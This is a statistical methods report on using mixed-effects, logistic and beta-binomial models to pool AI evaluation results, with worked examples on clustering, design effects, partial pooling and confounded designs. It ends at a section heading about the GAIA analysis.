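# Mixed-effects ordinal and count models for pooling AI evaluation results

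## What evaluation results consist of, and what a mixed-effects model adds

An AI evaluation is a test in which researchers give an AI system a set of prompts, such as questions, coding problems or simulated office jobs, and record how it does. Developers and governments use the results to compare systems or decide whether one is safe to release. Most of these systems run on large language models (LLMs) and are often called models themselves. In this report, "system" means the AI and "model" means a statistical model, an equation that describes how data come about. An attempt is one run of a system on one prompt.

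Evaluation results come in clusters. Ten attempts at one coding problem are all affected by that problem's difficulty, and all the grades from one rater are affected by that rater's strictness. Mixed-effects models are a standard tool for such data. Ecologists use them for chicks from the same clutch, and medical researchers use them for repeated measurements of one patient. Mixed-effects models remain uncommon among AI evaluators, according to *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and evaluators often report a single accuracy figure instead.

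### Three forms of result and their usual summaries

Most evaluation results are passes or failures, ordered grades, or counts. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has an example of each: whether a system passes, how coherent its response is on a scale of 1 to 10, and how many mistakes the response contains. Grades are harder to handle because, although a 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, the two steps may not be the same size.

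The usual summary of passes and failures is a pass rate with a standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that unlimited testing would give. For a pass rate p over n attempts, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), so a system that passes 75% of 300 attempts has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The formula comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of passes when attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of passing. A single attempt, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1−p). The variances of independent quantities add, so the number of passes has variance np(1−p).

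Counts are usually summarized as a rate with a Poisson standard error. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, which follows from the binomial variance. If we divide the testing time into a very large number n of short moments, each with the same tiny probability p of an incident and each independent of the rest, the variance of the count is np(1−p). Because 1−p is almost exactly 1, this is practically np, the mean. A count of 36 then has a standard error of about √36 = 6, so 36 incidents in 1,200 runs give a rate of 3.0 per 100 runs with a standard error of 0.5. This holds only if incidents arrive independently and at one constant rate. Incidents are not independent if an agent deletes a file by mistake and then deletes three more while trying to repair the damage, and the rate is not constant if one test scenario provokes far more incidents than the others.

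Grades are usually reported as a mean, with a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by √n. This error formula assumes that the grades are independent, and the mean treats every step on the scale as equal. The mean can also hide differences in how the grades are distributed. A system whose answers all earn a 3 has the same mean as one whose answers earn 1 and 5 in equal numbers.

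### When results vary more than the formula allows

Evaluations violate the assumption of independence more often than any other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, pointed out that several answers to the same question are not independent draws, and neither are answers to related questions, so a standard error that treats them as independent is wrong. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic's systems twice, once as if all questions were independent and once allowing for clusters of related questions. Allowing for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the increase depends on how similar the results within a cluster are,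 which an analyst has to measure for each test.

Agent tasks can be an extreme case. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gave several systems about ten attempts at each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistance. On most tasks, a system either passed every time or failed every time. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, a binomial model would predict ten passes or ten failures on only about one task in 500.

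Results are overdispersed when they vary more than the assumed distribution allows. Clustering is one cause. *Using observation-level random effects to model overdispersion in count data* (Harrison, 2014), a simulation study of parasite counts, lists others, including an omitted important predictor and a surplus of zeros. An analyst who ignores overdispersion will report standard errors that are too small and find differences that are not there. One remedy is to use a distribution that allows more variation, such as the negative binomial for counts, in which the underlying rate varies. A mixed-effects model goes further and attributes the extra variation to particular prompts, scenarios or raters.

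### The linear predictor and the link function

A mixed-effects model of passes, grades or counts is an extension of the generalised linear model, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, apply to LLM evaluations in this form:

g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The symbol μ is the expected outcome, such as the probability of a pass. The right-hand side is the linear predictor, a starting level β₀ plus a weighted sum of facts about the attempt. If x₁ is 0 for system A and 1 for system B, then β₁ is the difference between the two systems. A second variable x₂ could record whether a person or an AI judge did the grading. Dubois and colleagues estimate both differences at once on simulated grades and find that the AI judge grades lower than the human and that system A does better than system B.

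A weighted sum can take any value, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1 and a rate cannot be negative. The link function g converts between these scales. The usual link for passes and failures is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds of a pass, which raises a pass rate of 50% to 67% but a pass rate of 90% only to 95%. The usual link for counts is the logarithm, and adding 0.7 to the log of the rate roughly doubles the rate. Models for grades also commonly use log-odds, specifically the log-odds of landing above each cutpoint, a boundary between two neighbouring grades.

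### Fixed effects and random effects

The coefficient β₁ is a fixed effect, a separately estimated difference between conditions that the evaluator chose and cares about. Prompts are another matter. Nobody wants 60 separate verdicts on 60 coding tasks, which stand in for the many other tasks the evaluator could have written. A mixed-effects model therefore adds a random effect, one deviation for each prompt j:

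g(μ) = β₀ + β₁x + u_j, with u_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ²

The model estimates the spread τ² along with the fixed effects. A prompt with a positive u_j is easier than average. All attempts at a prompt share its u_j, which is how the equation accounts for clustering.

No single rule determines which effects are fixed and which are random. Harrison, Donaldson and colleagues (2018), in *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, base the choice on the aim of the analysis. Temperature is a fixed effect when an experimenter deliberately sets three temperatures. If a researcher measures five groups of animals out of the many in the wild, group is better treated as a random effect, because the researcher also wants to learn about the groups nobody measured.

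*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares the same AI systems through two channels, the programming interface that evaluators use and the chat window that the public uses. The channel is the fixed effect, and systems and questions have random effects. The estimated variance is 0.040 between questions and 0.004 between systems, which gives standard deviations of 20 and about 6 percentage points. The score thus depends a great deal on which questions are in the test. Random effects can apply to differences as well as starting levels, so the model also lets the gap between the two channels vary from one benchmark to the next.

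Spreads of this size also occur outside question-and-answer tests. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged the comments of AI and human peer reviewers, and the intraclass correlation was 0.25 to 0.29. This is the correlation between two results from the same cluster, here two comments on the same manuscript, so about a quarter of the variation lay between manuscripts.

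An average score doesn't show how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted mixed-effects models to the results of 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. NIST describes two tasks from one benchmark that had nearly the same average score, roughly 83%. One task has word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. The LLMs answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from each other. This matters when planning the next test, because more attempts per question reduce the uncertainty caused by inconsistency, but only more questions reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between questions.

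### Partial pooling

A mixed-effects model estimates a prompt's pass rate as a value between the rate observed on that prompt, which is noisy when there are few attempts, and the overall average, which doesn't account for differences between prompts. How close the estimate is to each depends on the data. This is called partial pooling, and the pull towards the average is called shrinkage.

The arithmetic is short for percentages on their own scale. The estimate for a prompt is w times its own pass rate plus (1−w) times the average, where

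w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

with n the number of attempts on the prompt and σ² the variance of a single attempt around the prompt's own rate. Take an average pass rate of 60% and a between-prompt variance of 0.04, the same as in the comparison of channels above. A single result has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which leaves 0.20 for σ². With one attempt, w is 1/6, and a prompt that the system passed once out of once gets an estimate of 67%. With ten attempts w is 2/3, and ten passes out of ten give 87%. A perfect record on ten attempts is better evidence than a perfect record on one, and the estimate moves accordingly.

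Pooling changes estimates only slightly when there is plenty of data. When Luettgau and colleagues compared two systems on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions each, the pooled estimates were close to the raw percentages. Pooling is more useful when clusters are small, as they tend to be in agent evaluations, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. But the model has to estimate τ² from the available clusters, and Harrison and colleagues advise having at least five. With fewer, the estimated spread may collapse to zero or otherwise be wrong.

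### Nested and crossed clusters

Clusters are nested when each smaller cluster belongs to only one larger cluster, as a question belongs to one benchmark. They are crossed when members of one grouping are paired with members of another, as when every rater grades answers from every system. Similarly, the model for medical imaging in *Regression models for analyzing radiological visual grading studies* has crossed random effects for patient and observer, because each grade belongs to both a patient and an observer.

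The test's design determines which of the two applies and limits what any model can recover. If one rater grades only system A's answers and another grades only system B's, no model can separate the effect of a strict rater from that of a weak system. If both raters grade both systems, a model can estimate the two effects separately.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 31,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Tasks were nested in benchmarks, and LLMs were partly crossed with scaffolds, the software that lets an LLM use tools and take actions. The team measured the reliability of rankings on a scale where 1 means that the scores reflect only lasting differences between the things ranked. Rankings of complete systems, each an LLM with its scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the LLMs alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some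 LLMs did well with one scaffold and poorly with another. The team could separate the effects of LLMs from those of scaffolds only because the two were partly crossed.

### An invented evaluation of two systems

An invented evaluation of two systems, A and B, illustrates all three forms of result. Both systems attempt the same 60 coding tasks, ten times each. Both also write one answer to each of the same 40 prompts, and the same three raters grade every answer from 1 to 5. Finally, both act as agents in the same 20 scenarios, with 100 runs per scenario, and the evaluators count incidents, such as an agent deleting a file it had no permission to touch. One run can contain several incidents.

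| Part | Prompts | Results per system | Form of result | What results share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 tasks, 10 attempts each | 600 | Pass or fail | Task |
| Written answers | 40 prompts, 1 answer each, 3 raters | 120 | Grade from 1 to 5 | Prompt, answer, rater |
| Agent runs | 20 scenarios, 100 runs each | 2,000 | Number of incidents | Scenario |

The design is crossed throughout because A and B share the same tasks, prompts, scenarios and raters. Attempts are nested in tasks, and runs are nested in scenarios. There are three raters, fewer than the five that Harrison and colleagues recommend, so the data will provide little information about how much raters in general differ in strictness.

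An evaluator could fit a separate model to each part of the results and report three differences between A and B. Decision makers tend to want a single difference, and there is no obvious way to combine the three coefficients into one. A coefficient of 0.7 for B relative to A means double the odds of a pass on the coding tasks and double the odds of a better grade, but for incidents it means twice as many, which counts against B.

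One way around the mismatch is to reduce every result to yes or no. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with an ordered score for the significance of a comment, keeping only whether the comment reached the top level, so that all three of its measures were on the log-odds scale. This discards every distinction below the top level, and a common scale does not make a passed coding task and an avoided incident the same kind of thing. If A passes more coding tasks than B, earns slightly lower grades and causes fewer incidents, can these results support one statement about the two?

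## Deciding what to estimate and how to lay out the data

Any comparison of systems A and B applies to some set of prompts, and the analyst has to decide which set. Suppose A passes more attempts at the 60 coding tasks than B. A company that needs exactly those 60 tasks done only has to consider whether A would do better again on another ten attempts at each. A company that wants help with coding in general also has to consider that a different 60 tasks might have favoured B, so it needs a wider error bar for the same results.

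### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues named these two targets in their February 2026 report, NIST AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those. A plain average gives the same figure for both, so a reader who sees only "83%" cannot tell which one the evaluator meant.

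The report covers 22 LLMs tested on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). For GPQA-Diamond, NIST compares the widths of 95% confidence intervals from three methods. The simplest uses the usual standard error of the average question score, calculated from the standard deviation of the scores. A second "regression-free" method also works from averages but uses several attempts at each question. The third is a mixed-effects model.

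For benchmark accuracy, the simple method gave intervals that were much too wide. The standard deviation of the scores includes the spread between easy and hard questions, which creates no uncertainty when the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy, that spread belongs in the error bar, and the simple method was valid, though its intervals were the widest of the three. Repeated attempts narrowed them, and the mixed-effects model narrowed them further. Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so two LLMs can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in how they would do on similar questions.

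The mixed-effects model is more precise because it makes more assumptions. A standard version assumes that question difficulties are normally distributed on the log-odds scale and that repeated attempts at a question are independent once its difficulty is known. A batch of questions that every system fails because the answer keys are wrong would violate the first assumption. NIST therefore limits its finding to models that are "well specified". The model's difficulty estimates for each question are of some help in checking this. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the LLMs, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Either people and LLMs find different questions hard or some of the labels are wrong.

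How variance splits between and within questions also matters when choosing whether to estimate benchmark or generalized accuracy. Inconsistent answers to the same question add uncertainty to both estimates, whereas differences between questions add uncertainty only to generalized accuracy. Of the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks described earlier, the table task had more consistent answers but more varied questions. With equal numbers of questions and several attempts at each, the table task therefore gives a more precise estimate of benchmark accuracy than the other task, but a less precise estimate of generalized accuracy.

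### Clark's argument about language materials

Psychologists who study language ran into this problem long before AI evaluators did. Edmund Coleman raised it in 1964, and Herbert Clark made it widely known in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One researcher picks some nouns and some verbs at random, tests a group of people on them and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. Another researcher picks different words and finds the opposite. Both findings could hold up with any number of new participants, because the first researcher's nouns really are easier than the first researcher's verbs, and the reverse is true of the second researcher's words. But neither finding generalizes to nouns and verbs as a whole,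 because both researchers allowed for variation between people but not between words.

Testing more people does not make up for using few stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed brain scans of 111 people viewing ten angry and ten fearful faces. When the model treated the faces as fixed, the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to the angry faces, and the difference was 3.3 times the standard deviation of the estimate. When the model let responses vary from face to face, the ratio fell to 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference. In simulations, the exaggeration grew with the number of participants and shrank with the number of stimuli. Similarly, an evaluator who runs a thousand attempts at each of ten prompts gets a very precise measurement of only those ten prompts.

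The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its content. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, using 500 random lists per condition. It answered correctly 48% of the time. A trivial rewording of the question raised this to 76%, and replacing "mango" and "peach" in the lists with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 30%. The usual binomial margin of error for 500 trials, about 4 points, covers only the choice of lists. An evaluation that uses a single wording can't estimate how much the wording matters.

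Clark's argument has also changed how a result about AI is read. For the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. They tested 25 LLMs, found that they did consistently worse on the variants, and took this as a sign that LLMs do not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the LLMs and gave each original problem and its variants a shared random effect. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The other 12 may still have done slightly worse on the variants, since a test built on 100 problems can easily miss a small decline, but the evidence does not show that every LLM declined.

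### Hand-picked prompts are not a random sample

*Statistical models*, a chapter on the analysis of language data, describes the dispute between Clark and critics who pointed out that researchers choose their materials by hand. In 1976 Wike and Church objected that a random effect, as usually defined, requires units drawn at random from a population, whereas Clark had asked only that the materials not exhaust the population. Wike and Church advised researchers to keep treating materials as fixed, and argued that generality comes from repeating a study and that no statistical procedure can replace repetition.

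Evaluators hand-pick prompts too, keeping those that are easy to grade and dropping those that every system already passes. A random effect for prompts then describes other prompts that the same people would produce in the same way, a limit Clark accepted. Evaluators cannot tell from the estimated spread between prompts whether users ask for quite different things.

The objection narrows the conclusion, but it is a poor reason to leave variation between prompts out of the error bar. Keith Smith, another participant in the 1976 exchange, suggested asking whether an effect would still be convincing if the materials had been a sample. Raaijmakers later advised researchers to treat items as random if a valid replication could use other items, because that is the more cautious choice. Westfall and colleagues similarly use "random" to mean only that other stimuli would have served just as well.

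Coleman eventually proposed reporting both analyses, which seems the best policy for evaluations too. A report on the 60 coding tasks would give one error bar for those tasks and a wider one for other tasks the same authors might have written.

### Which parts are fixed and which are random

The imagined replication also applies to other parts of an evaluation. A part that would stay the same is a candidate for a fixed effect, and one that would be replaced is a candidate for a random effect.

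| Part | Fixed if | Random if |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The aim is to compare these particular systems | They stand for other systems, as in a comparison of two access channels |
| Prompts | They make up the whole job or cover every possible case | Other prompts would have served as well |
| Raters | The same few will do all the grading in future | Others from the same pool could take their place |
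| Benchmarks | Each measures a skill that matters in itself | Together they stand for a broader ability |

Some claims can be refuted without generalizing to a population of prompts. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, points out that a single stimulus can refute a claim that something is always the case. If a developer says that an agent never deletes files without permission, one unauthorized deletion in one scenario shows that the claim is false.

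AI judges are harder to classify as fixed or random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts and their wordings as random but systems and AI judges as fixed, because evaluators choose a judge deliberately and seldom want to generalise to all possible judges. Temperature, the setting that controls how much an LLM's output varies, is also fixed, like the dose of a drug. A fixed judge can still distort a result. In Messing's analysis of 141 responses to safety prompts, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding prompts does not reduce the variance that comes from the judges. In Messing's simulations, intervals that left out variation from judges and wording became less likely to contain the true value as the number of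 prompts grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that was still inaccurate.

Sometimes the reason for a random effect is practical. *DEPART* (2026) covers 7 LLMs, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, and an LLM may be unusually good in one language or on one benchmark. There are hundreds of such pairings, too many to estimate separately with any stability, so its statistical model treats them as random, and partial pooling pulls the estimates for poorly measured pairings towards zero. The invented evaluation, however, has only three raters, so it is sensible to give each a fixed effect and limit the conclusions to those three.

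### One row per attempt or rating

A mixed-effects model needs a table with one row for each attempt, or one for each rating if several raters grade the same answer. The invented evaluation has 1,200 rows for coding, 240 for written answers and 4,000 for agent runs. Five of them might look like this:

| System | Version | Prompt | Family | Rater | Repeat | Result | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
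| A | 1.2 | code-07 | sorting | – | 3 | 1 (pass) | – |
| B | 2.0 | code-07 | sorting | – | 3 | 0 (fail) | – |
| A | 1.2 | text-12 | complaints | R1 | 1 | 4 | – |
| A | 1.2 | text-12 | complaints | R2 | 1 | 3 | – |
| B | 2.0 | agent-05 | file clean-up | – | 41 | 2 incidents | 1 run |

The software uses the identifiers to match results that belong together. Task code-07 must have the same label for both systems, or the software will treat it as two unrelated tasks. If two benchmarks both number their questions from 1, the labels need a prefix to distinguish the two question 1s. The version column is needed because providers update systems without renaming them, and results from before and after an update may not be comparable.

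A prompt family is a group of prompts with a common origin. In GSM-Symbolic, each original problem and its 50 variants form a family, and without a family column an analyst would treat 5,000 variants of 100 problems as 5,000 unrelated questions. Długosz and colleagues write their model in a common software notation:

Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Id)

Each name is a column of the table. "Correct" is the outcome, "Variant" is a fixed effect for the difference between the new versions and the originals, and "(1 | Id)" gives each family its own random intercept.

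The repeat column distinguishes repeated attempts at the same prompt. With only one attempt, you can't tell whether an unusual result is due to the prompt or to chance. *DEPART* has a single score for each combination of LLM, benchmark and language, so its model doesn't include an effect for the three-way combination, which would be indistinguishable from noise. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one output per prompt may overestimate how much prompts matter, because they attribute the LLM's own randomness to the prompt.

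Count data also need a column for exposure and a row for each run without incidents, because a rate can't be calculated from a log that lists only incidents.

### What averaging first destroys

Evaluators often average their results before analysing them, which discards much of the information in this table. A pass rate of 60% over ten attempts at each of 60 tasks could mean that a system passed every task six times, or that it always passed 36 tasks and always failed the other 24.

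Averaging within each task preserves the differences between tasks but loses the number of attempts. A task with 7 passes in 10 and one with 70 in 100 both become 70%, although partial pooling should move the second figure less. Recording "7 out of 10" avoids this, and is all a binomial model needs if all ten attempts took place under the same conditions.

*Statistical models* analyzes a small constructed dataset of reaction times in which eight people respond to eight items, four each of two types. Averaging over the items gives each person one mean per type. The types differ by 22.4, with p = 0.03, which most researchers would report as a finding. Averaging over the people instead gives one mean per item, and the same difference has p = 0.19. The first analysis discards the variation between items, which is large here. A mixed-effects model of all 64 responses gives the difference a standard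 error of 17.1, about twice the 8.2 implied by the first analysis.

Requiring both analyses to be significant is only a partial remedy, because each still leaves out one source of variation. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that either test alone could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

### Two designs that no model can rescue

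A complete table is of little use if the design of the evaluation confounds two effects, meaning that they always occur together. Take the earlier case of one rater per system, and suppose that A's answers average 3.9 from rater 1 and B's average 3.4 from rater 2. Leaving chance aside, the gap is a sum of two differences:

observed gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + (leniency of rater 1 − leniency of rater 2)

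If rater 1 grades only system A, rater 2 grades only system B, and A's average grade is 0.5 higher, there are several possible explanations. A may be half a grade better, the systems may be equally good and rater 2 half a grade stricter, or A may even be worse and rater 1 very lenient. Every combination that adds up to 0.5 fits the data equally well, and grading ten thousand more answers this way would only measure the 0.5 more precisely. Adding a random effect for raters does not help, because the coefficient for the systems already accounts for the whole gap, and the software may well report that raters do not differ. Having both raters grade even some of the same answers would solve the problem.

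The second hopeless design gives each system its own prompts, with none shared. This happens when one developer reports a score on its own coding test and a rival reports a score on a different one. The gap between the scores is the difference between the systems plus the difference in how easy the tests are, and again we can estimate only the sum.

Two systems can still be compared on separate prompts if an evaluator draws both sets at random from one pool. Neither system then has an easier test on average, but chance differences between the sets add about τ²/m₁ + τ²/m₂ to the variance of the estimated gap, where τ² is the variance between prompts and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of prompts in the two sets. A mixed-effects model can estimate this added variance. The model can also be fitted to the two developers' tests and will produce an error bar, but the calculation assumes that both tests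 come from the same population of prompts, and nobody knows whether they do. Giving both systems the same prompts avoids this problem, and even a partial overlap allows some direct comparison.

A model can also help when confounding is only partial. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants in GSM-Symbolic tend to contain larger numbers than the original problems, so a lower score might reflect harder arithmetic instead of unfamiliar wording. Both sets contain a range of number sizes, so they could add number size as a second fixed effect. Half of the remaining significant changes were then no longer significant. If every variant had contained larger numbers than every original, the model could have separated the two explanations only by assuming how accuracy changes with number size.

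## Modelling pass/fail results when prompts are attempted repeatedly

Suppose system A passes 360 of its 600 attempts at the coding tasks in the invented evaluation, or 60%. The binomial formula gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/600), or 2.0 percentage points, which would be correct if A had a 60% chance of passing every task. But some tasks are easier than others, so ten attempts at one task give less information about A's coding ability than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

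### The variance of repeated attempts

Let θ be A's probability of passing a particular task, and let θ vary between tasks with mean π and variance τ². If A makes n attempts at a randomly chosen task, the number of passes Y varies partly through luck. For a task with a known θ, luck contributes the binomial variance nθ(1−θ). The expected number of passes, nθ, also differs from task to task, which contributes n²τ². The average of θ(1−θ) over all tasks is π(1−π) − τ², so the total is

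Var(Y) = n[π(1−π) − τ²] + n²τ² = nπ(1−π) + n(n−1)τ²

A single attempt has variance π(1−π), and the part of it that lies between tasks is τ². The intraclass correlation ρ is the ratio of the two, τ²/[π(1−π)], and it equals the correlation between two attempts at the same task. Substituting ρ gives

Var(Y) = nπ(1−π)[1 + (n−1)ρ]

This is the beta-binomial variance, though the derivation holds for any distribution of θ with this mean and variance. The term in square brackets is the design effect, a concept from survey sampling that *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits to a 1965 textbook by Leslie Kish. If ρ is 0, all tasks are equally hard, so the design effect is 1 and the binomial formula is correct. If ρ is 1, A either always passes a task or always fails it, so the design effect is n and nine of every ten attempts add no precision to the average.

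### Sixty tasks with ten attempts each

If ρ = 0.5 for the invented coding tasks, the variance of a single attempt, 0.24, splits equally into 0.12 between tasks and 0.12 within them. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the variance of the pass rate is 5.5 × 0.24/600 = 0.0022 and the standard error is 4.7 points. A's 600 attempts estimate the pass rate about as precisely as single attempts at 109 different tasks would.

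The standard error of 4.7 points applies to accuracy on new tasks (generalized accuracy). For accuracy on these exact tasks (benchmark accuracy), only the variance within tasks counts, so the standard error is √(0.12/600), or 1.4 points. Pooling all 600 attempts gives 2.0 points, which is too small for new tasks and too large for these ones.

If A had attempted 600 different tasks once each, a standard error of 2.0 points would be correct for new tasks. The table compares four ways of allocating 600 attempts, all with ρ = 0.5.

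| Design | Standard error for new tasks | Standard error for these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 10 attempts each | 4.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 120 tasks, 5 attempts each | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 300 tasks, 2 attempts each | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 600 tasks, 1 attempt each | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

If the estimate is meant to apply to new tasks, the number of tasks also limits how small the error can get. Even unlimited attempts at the same 60 tasks would leave an error of √(0.12/60), or 4.5 points. Going from ten attempts per task to a hundred would take 5,400 more runs and reduce the error by only 0.2 points.

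Repeated attempts can still be good value when tasks are expensive to write. If a new task costs c times as much as one attempt, about √(c(1−ρ)/ρ) attempts per task gives the lowest error for a given budget. For a task that costs as much as 25 attempts, this is five attempts when ρ = 0.5 and fewer than two when ρ = 0.9.

These are errors for one system's pass rate, and a comparison of A with B can be more precise because both attempt the same tasks. Suppose that B's pass rates vary as much from task to task as A's, and that the correlation between the two systems' rates is 0.8. The standard error of the gap for new tasks is then

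√(2 × 0.12 × (1 − 0.8)/60 + 2 × 0.12/600) = 3.5 points

If each system had its own 60 tasks from the same pool, the standard error would be 6.6 points. An 8-point lead for A would be 2.3 standard errors with shared tasks and 1.2 with separate tasks.

### What single attempts cannot reveal

With one attempt per task, n − 1 is zero, so the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ. One system might have a 60% chance of passing each of 600 tasks, while another always passes 360 of them and always fails the rest. A single attempt at each task could give 360 passes and 240 failures for both.

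The usual test for overdispersion doesn't work on single pass/fail results. It uses the dispersion ratio, which is the Pearson chi-square statistic divided by its degrees of freedom. The chi-square is calculated by dividing each result's squared distance from its expected value by the variance that the binomial model predicts, then summing over all results. For N single passes and failures with a common estimated pass rate, this sum is always exactly N. The ratio is therefore always N/(N−1), here 600/599, which is so close to 1 that it seems to show no overdispersion.

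The same statistic is informative when each of the 60 tasks is attempted ten times. We compare each task's number of passes with the expected six, and the ratio should be near the design effect of 5.5. Solving for ρ then gives (5.5 − 1)/9 = 0.5.

With one attempt per task, the data cannot identify ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same task. For new tasks, the standard error of 2.0 points is correct for any ρ because the 600 tasks are independent draws. For these exact tasks, the true standard error could be anything from 0 to about 2.0 points, and the data cannot narrow that range. An analyst could still use single attempts to measure correlation at another level, such as within families if the 600 tasks came in 60 families of ten.

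The ordinary standard error is also correct for repeated attempts if the analyst first averages the attempts within each task. In the invented example, the 60 task averages have a variance of 0.12 + 0.12/10 = 0.132. Their standard deviation is 36.3 points, and dividing by √60 gives a standard error of 4.7 points, the same as before. An analyst who then multiplied by the square root of the design effect would count the clustering twice. Averaging first works when the goal is to generalise to new tasks, the tasks are independent of each other, and each has about the same number of attempts.

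### The logistic mixed model

An average with an error bar may be all that a decision maker needs. A model becomes useful when the analyst wants to adjust for several conditions at once, handle unequal numbers of attempts or estimate the difficulty of individual tasks. The logistic mixed model adds the variation between tasks to the log-odds of a pass. For system i on task j, with n attempts:

passes ~ Binomial(n, p_ij)

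ln(p_ij/(1−p_ij)) = β₀ + β₁x_i + u_j, with u_j drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ω²

Here x is 0 for A and 1 for B, and ω is the standard deviation of task difficulty on the log-odds scale. An average pass rate of 60% with ρ = 0.5 corresponds to a β₀ of about 0.8 and an ω of about 2.7.

A β₀ of 0.8 corresponds to a pass rate of 69%, although A passes 60% of its attempts. The 69% is a conditional estimate, for a typical task whose random effect is zero, and the 60% is a marginal estimate, averaged over all tasks. The marginal estimate is lower because the typical task's pass rate is already closer to 100% than to 0%, so easier tasks exceed 69% by less than equally harder tasks fall below it. Averaging over tasks also shrinks the differences between systems. If β₁ is 0.7, B's pass rate is 13 percentage points higher than A's on a typical task (82% against 69%), but only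 8 points higher averaged over all tasks (68% against 60%). A reader who sees the conditional estimates may expect a larger improvement than a user would experience.

The intraclass correlation also depends on the scale. Software for logistic models often reports it on the log-odds scale as ω²/(ω² + 3.29), where 3.29 is the variance of the standard logistic distribution. That gives 0.69 in this example, but the design effect formula requires the correlation between pass/fail results on the same prompt, which is 0.5.

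### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model puts the extra variation directly into the pass probability. Luettgau and colleagues write it as

passes ~ Binomial(n, θ), with θ drawn from Beta(α, β), where α = pφ and β = (1−p)φ

Each prompt's pass probability, θ, follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The distribution has mean p, and the log-odds of p can depend on the system and other conditions. A larger φ keeps θ closer to p. The intraclass correlation is 1/(φ+1). When φ is very large, θ hardly varies around p and the model is close to an ordinary binomial.

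In the invented case, φ is 1, α is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When both α and β are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, with most of its mass near 0 and 1. The model predicts that A will pass all ten attempts on 26% of tasks and fail all ten on 11%, or about 23 of the 60 tasks altogether. If A had a constant 60% chance of passing each attempt on every task, we would expect fewer than one such task.

If there is only one system and each row records a task's total, such as "7 out of 10", either the random effect u_j or the beta distribution is enough. Both describe how much tasks differ, and their effects are hard to separate in such data. If each row is a single attempt with its own θ, the beta distribution adds nothing, because n is 1.

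With two or more systems, the models make different assumptions about shared tasks:

- In the logistic mixed model, both systems share the same u_j. A hard task is hard for both, and B's advantage in log-odds is the same on every task. If A always passes some tasks that B always fails, and the reverse happens on others, this assumption is wrong and the standard error of the gap for new tasks will be too small.
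- In the beta-binomial model, each pairing of system and task has its own θ. Nothing in the model connects A's result on a task with B's, so the analysis loses the benefit of the shared tasks. In the example above, the error of the gap would be about 6.6 points instead of 3.5.

The solution is to use both a random effect for the difficulty that systems share and a beta distribution for the remaining variation. A second random effect for each pairing of system and task would have nearly the same effect as the beta distribution.

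### The GAIA analysis in HiBayES

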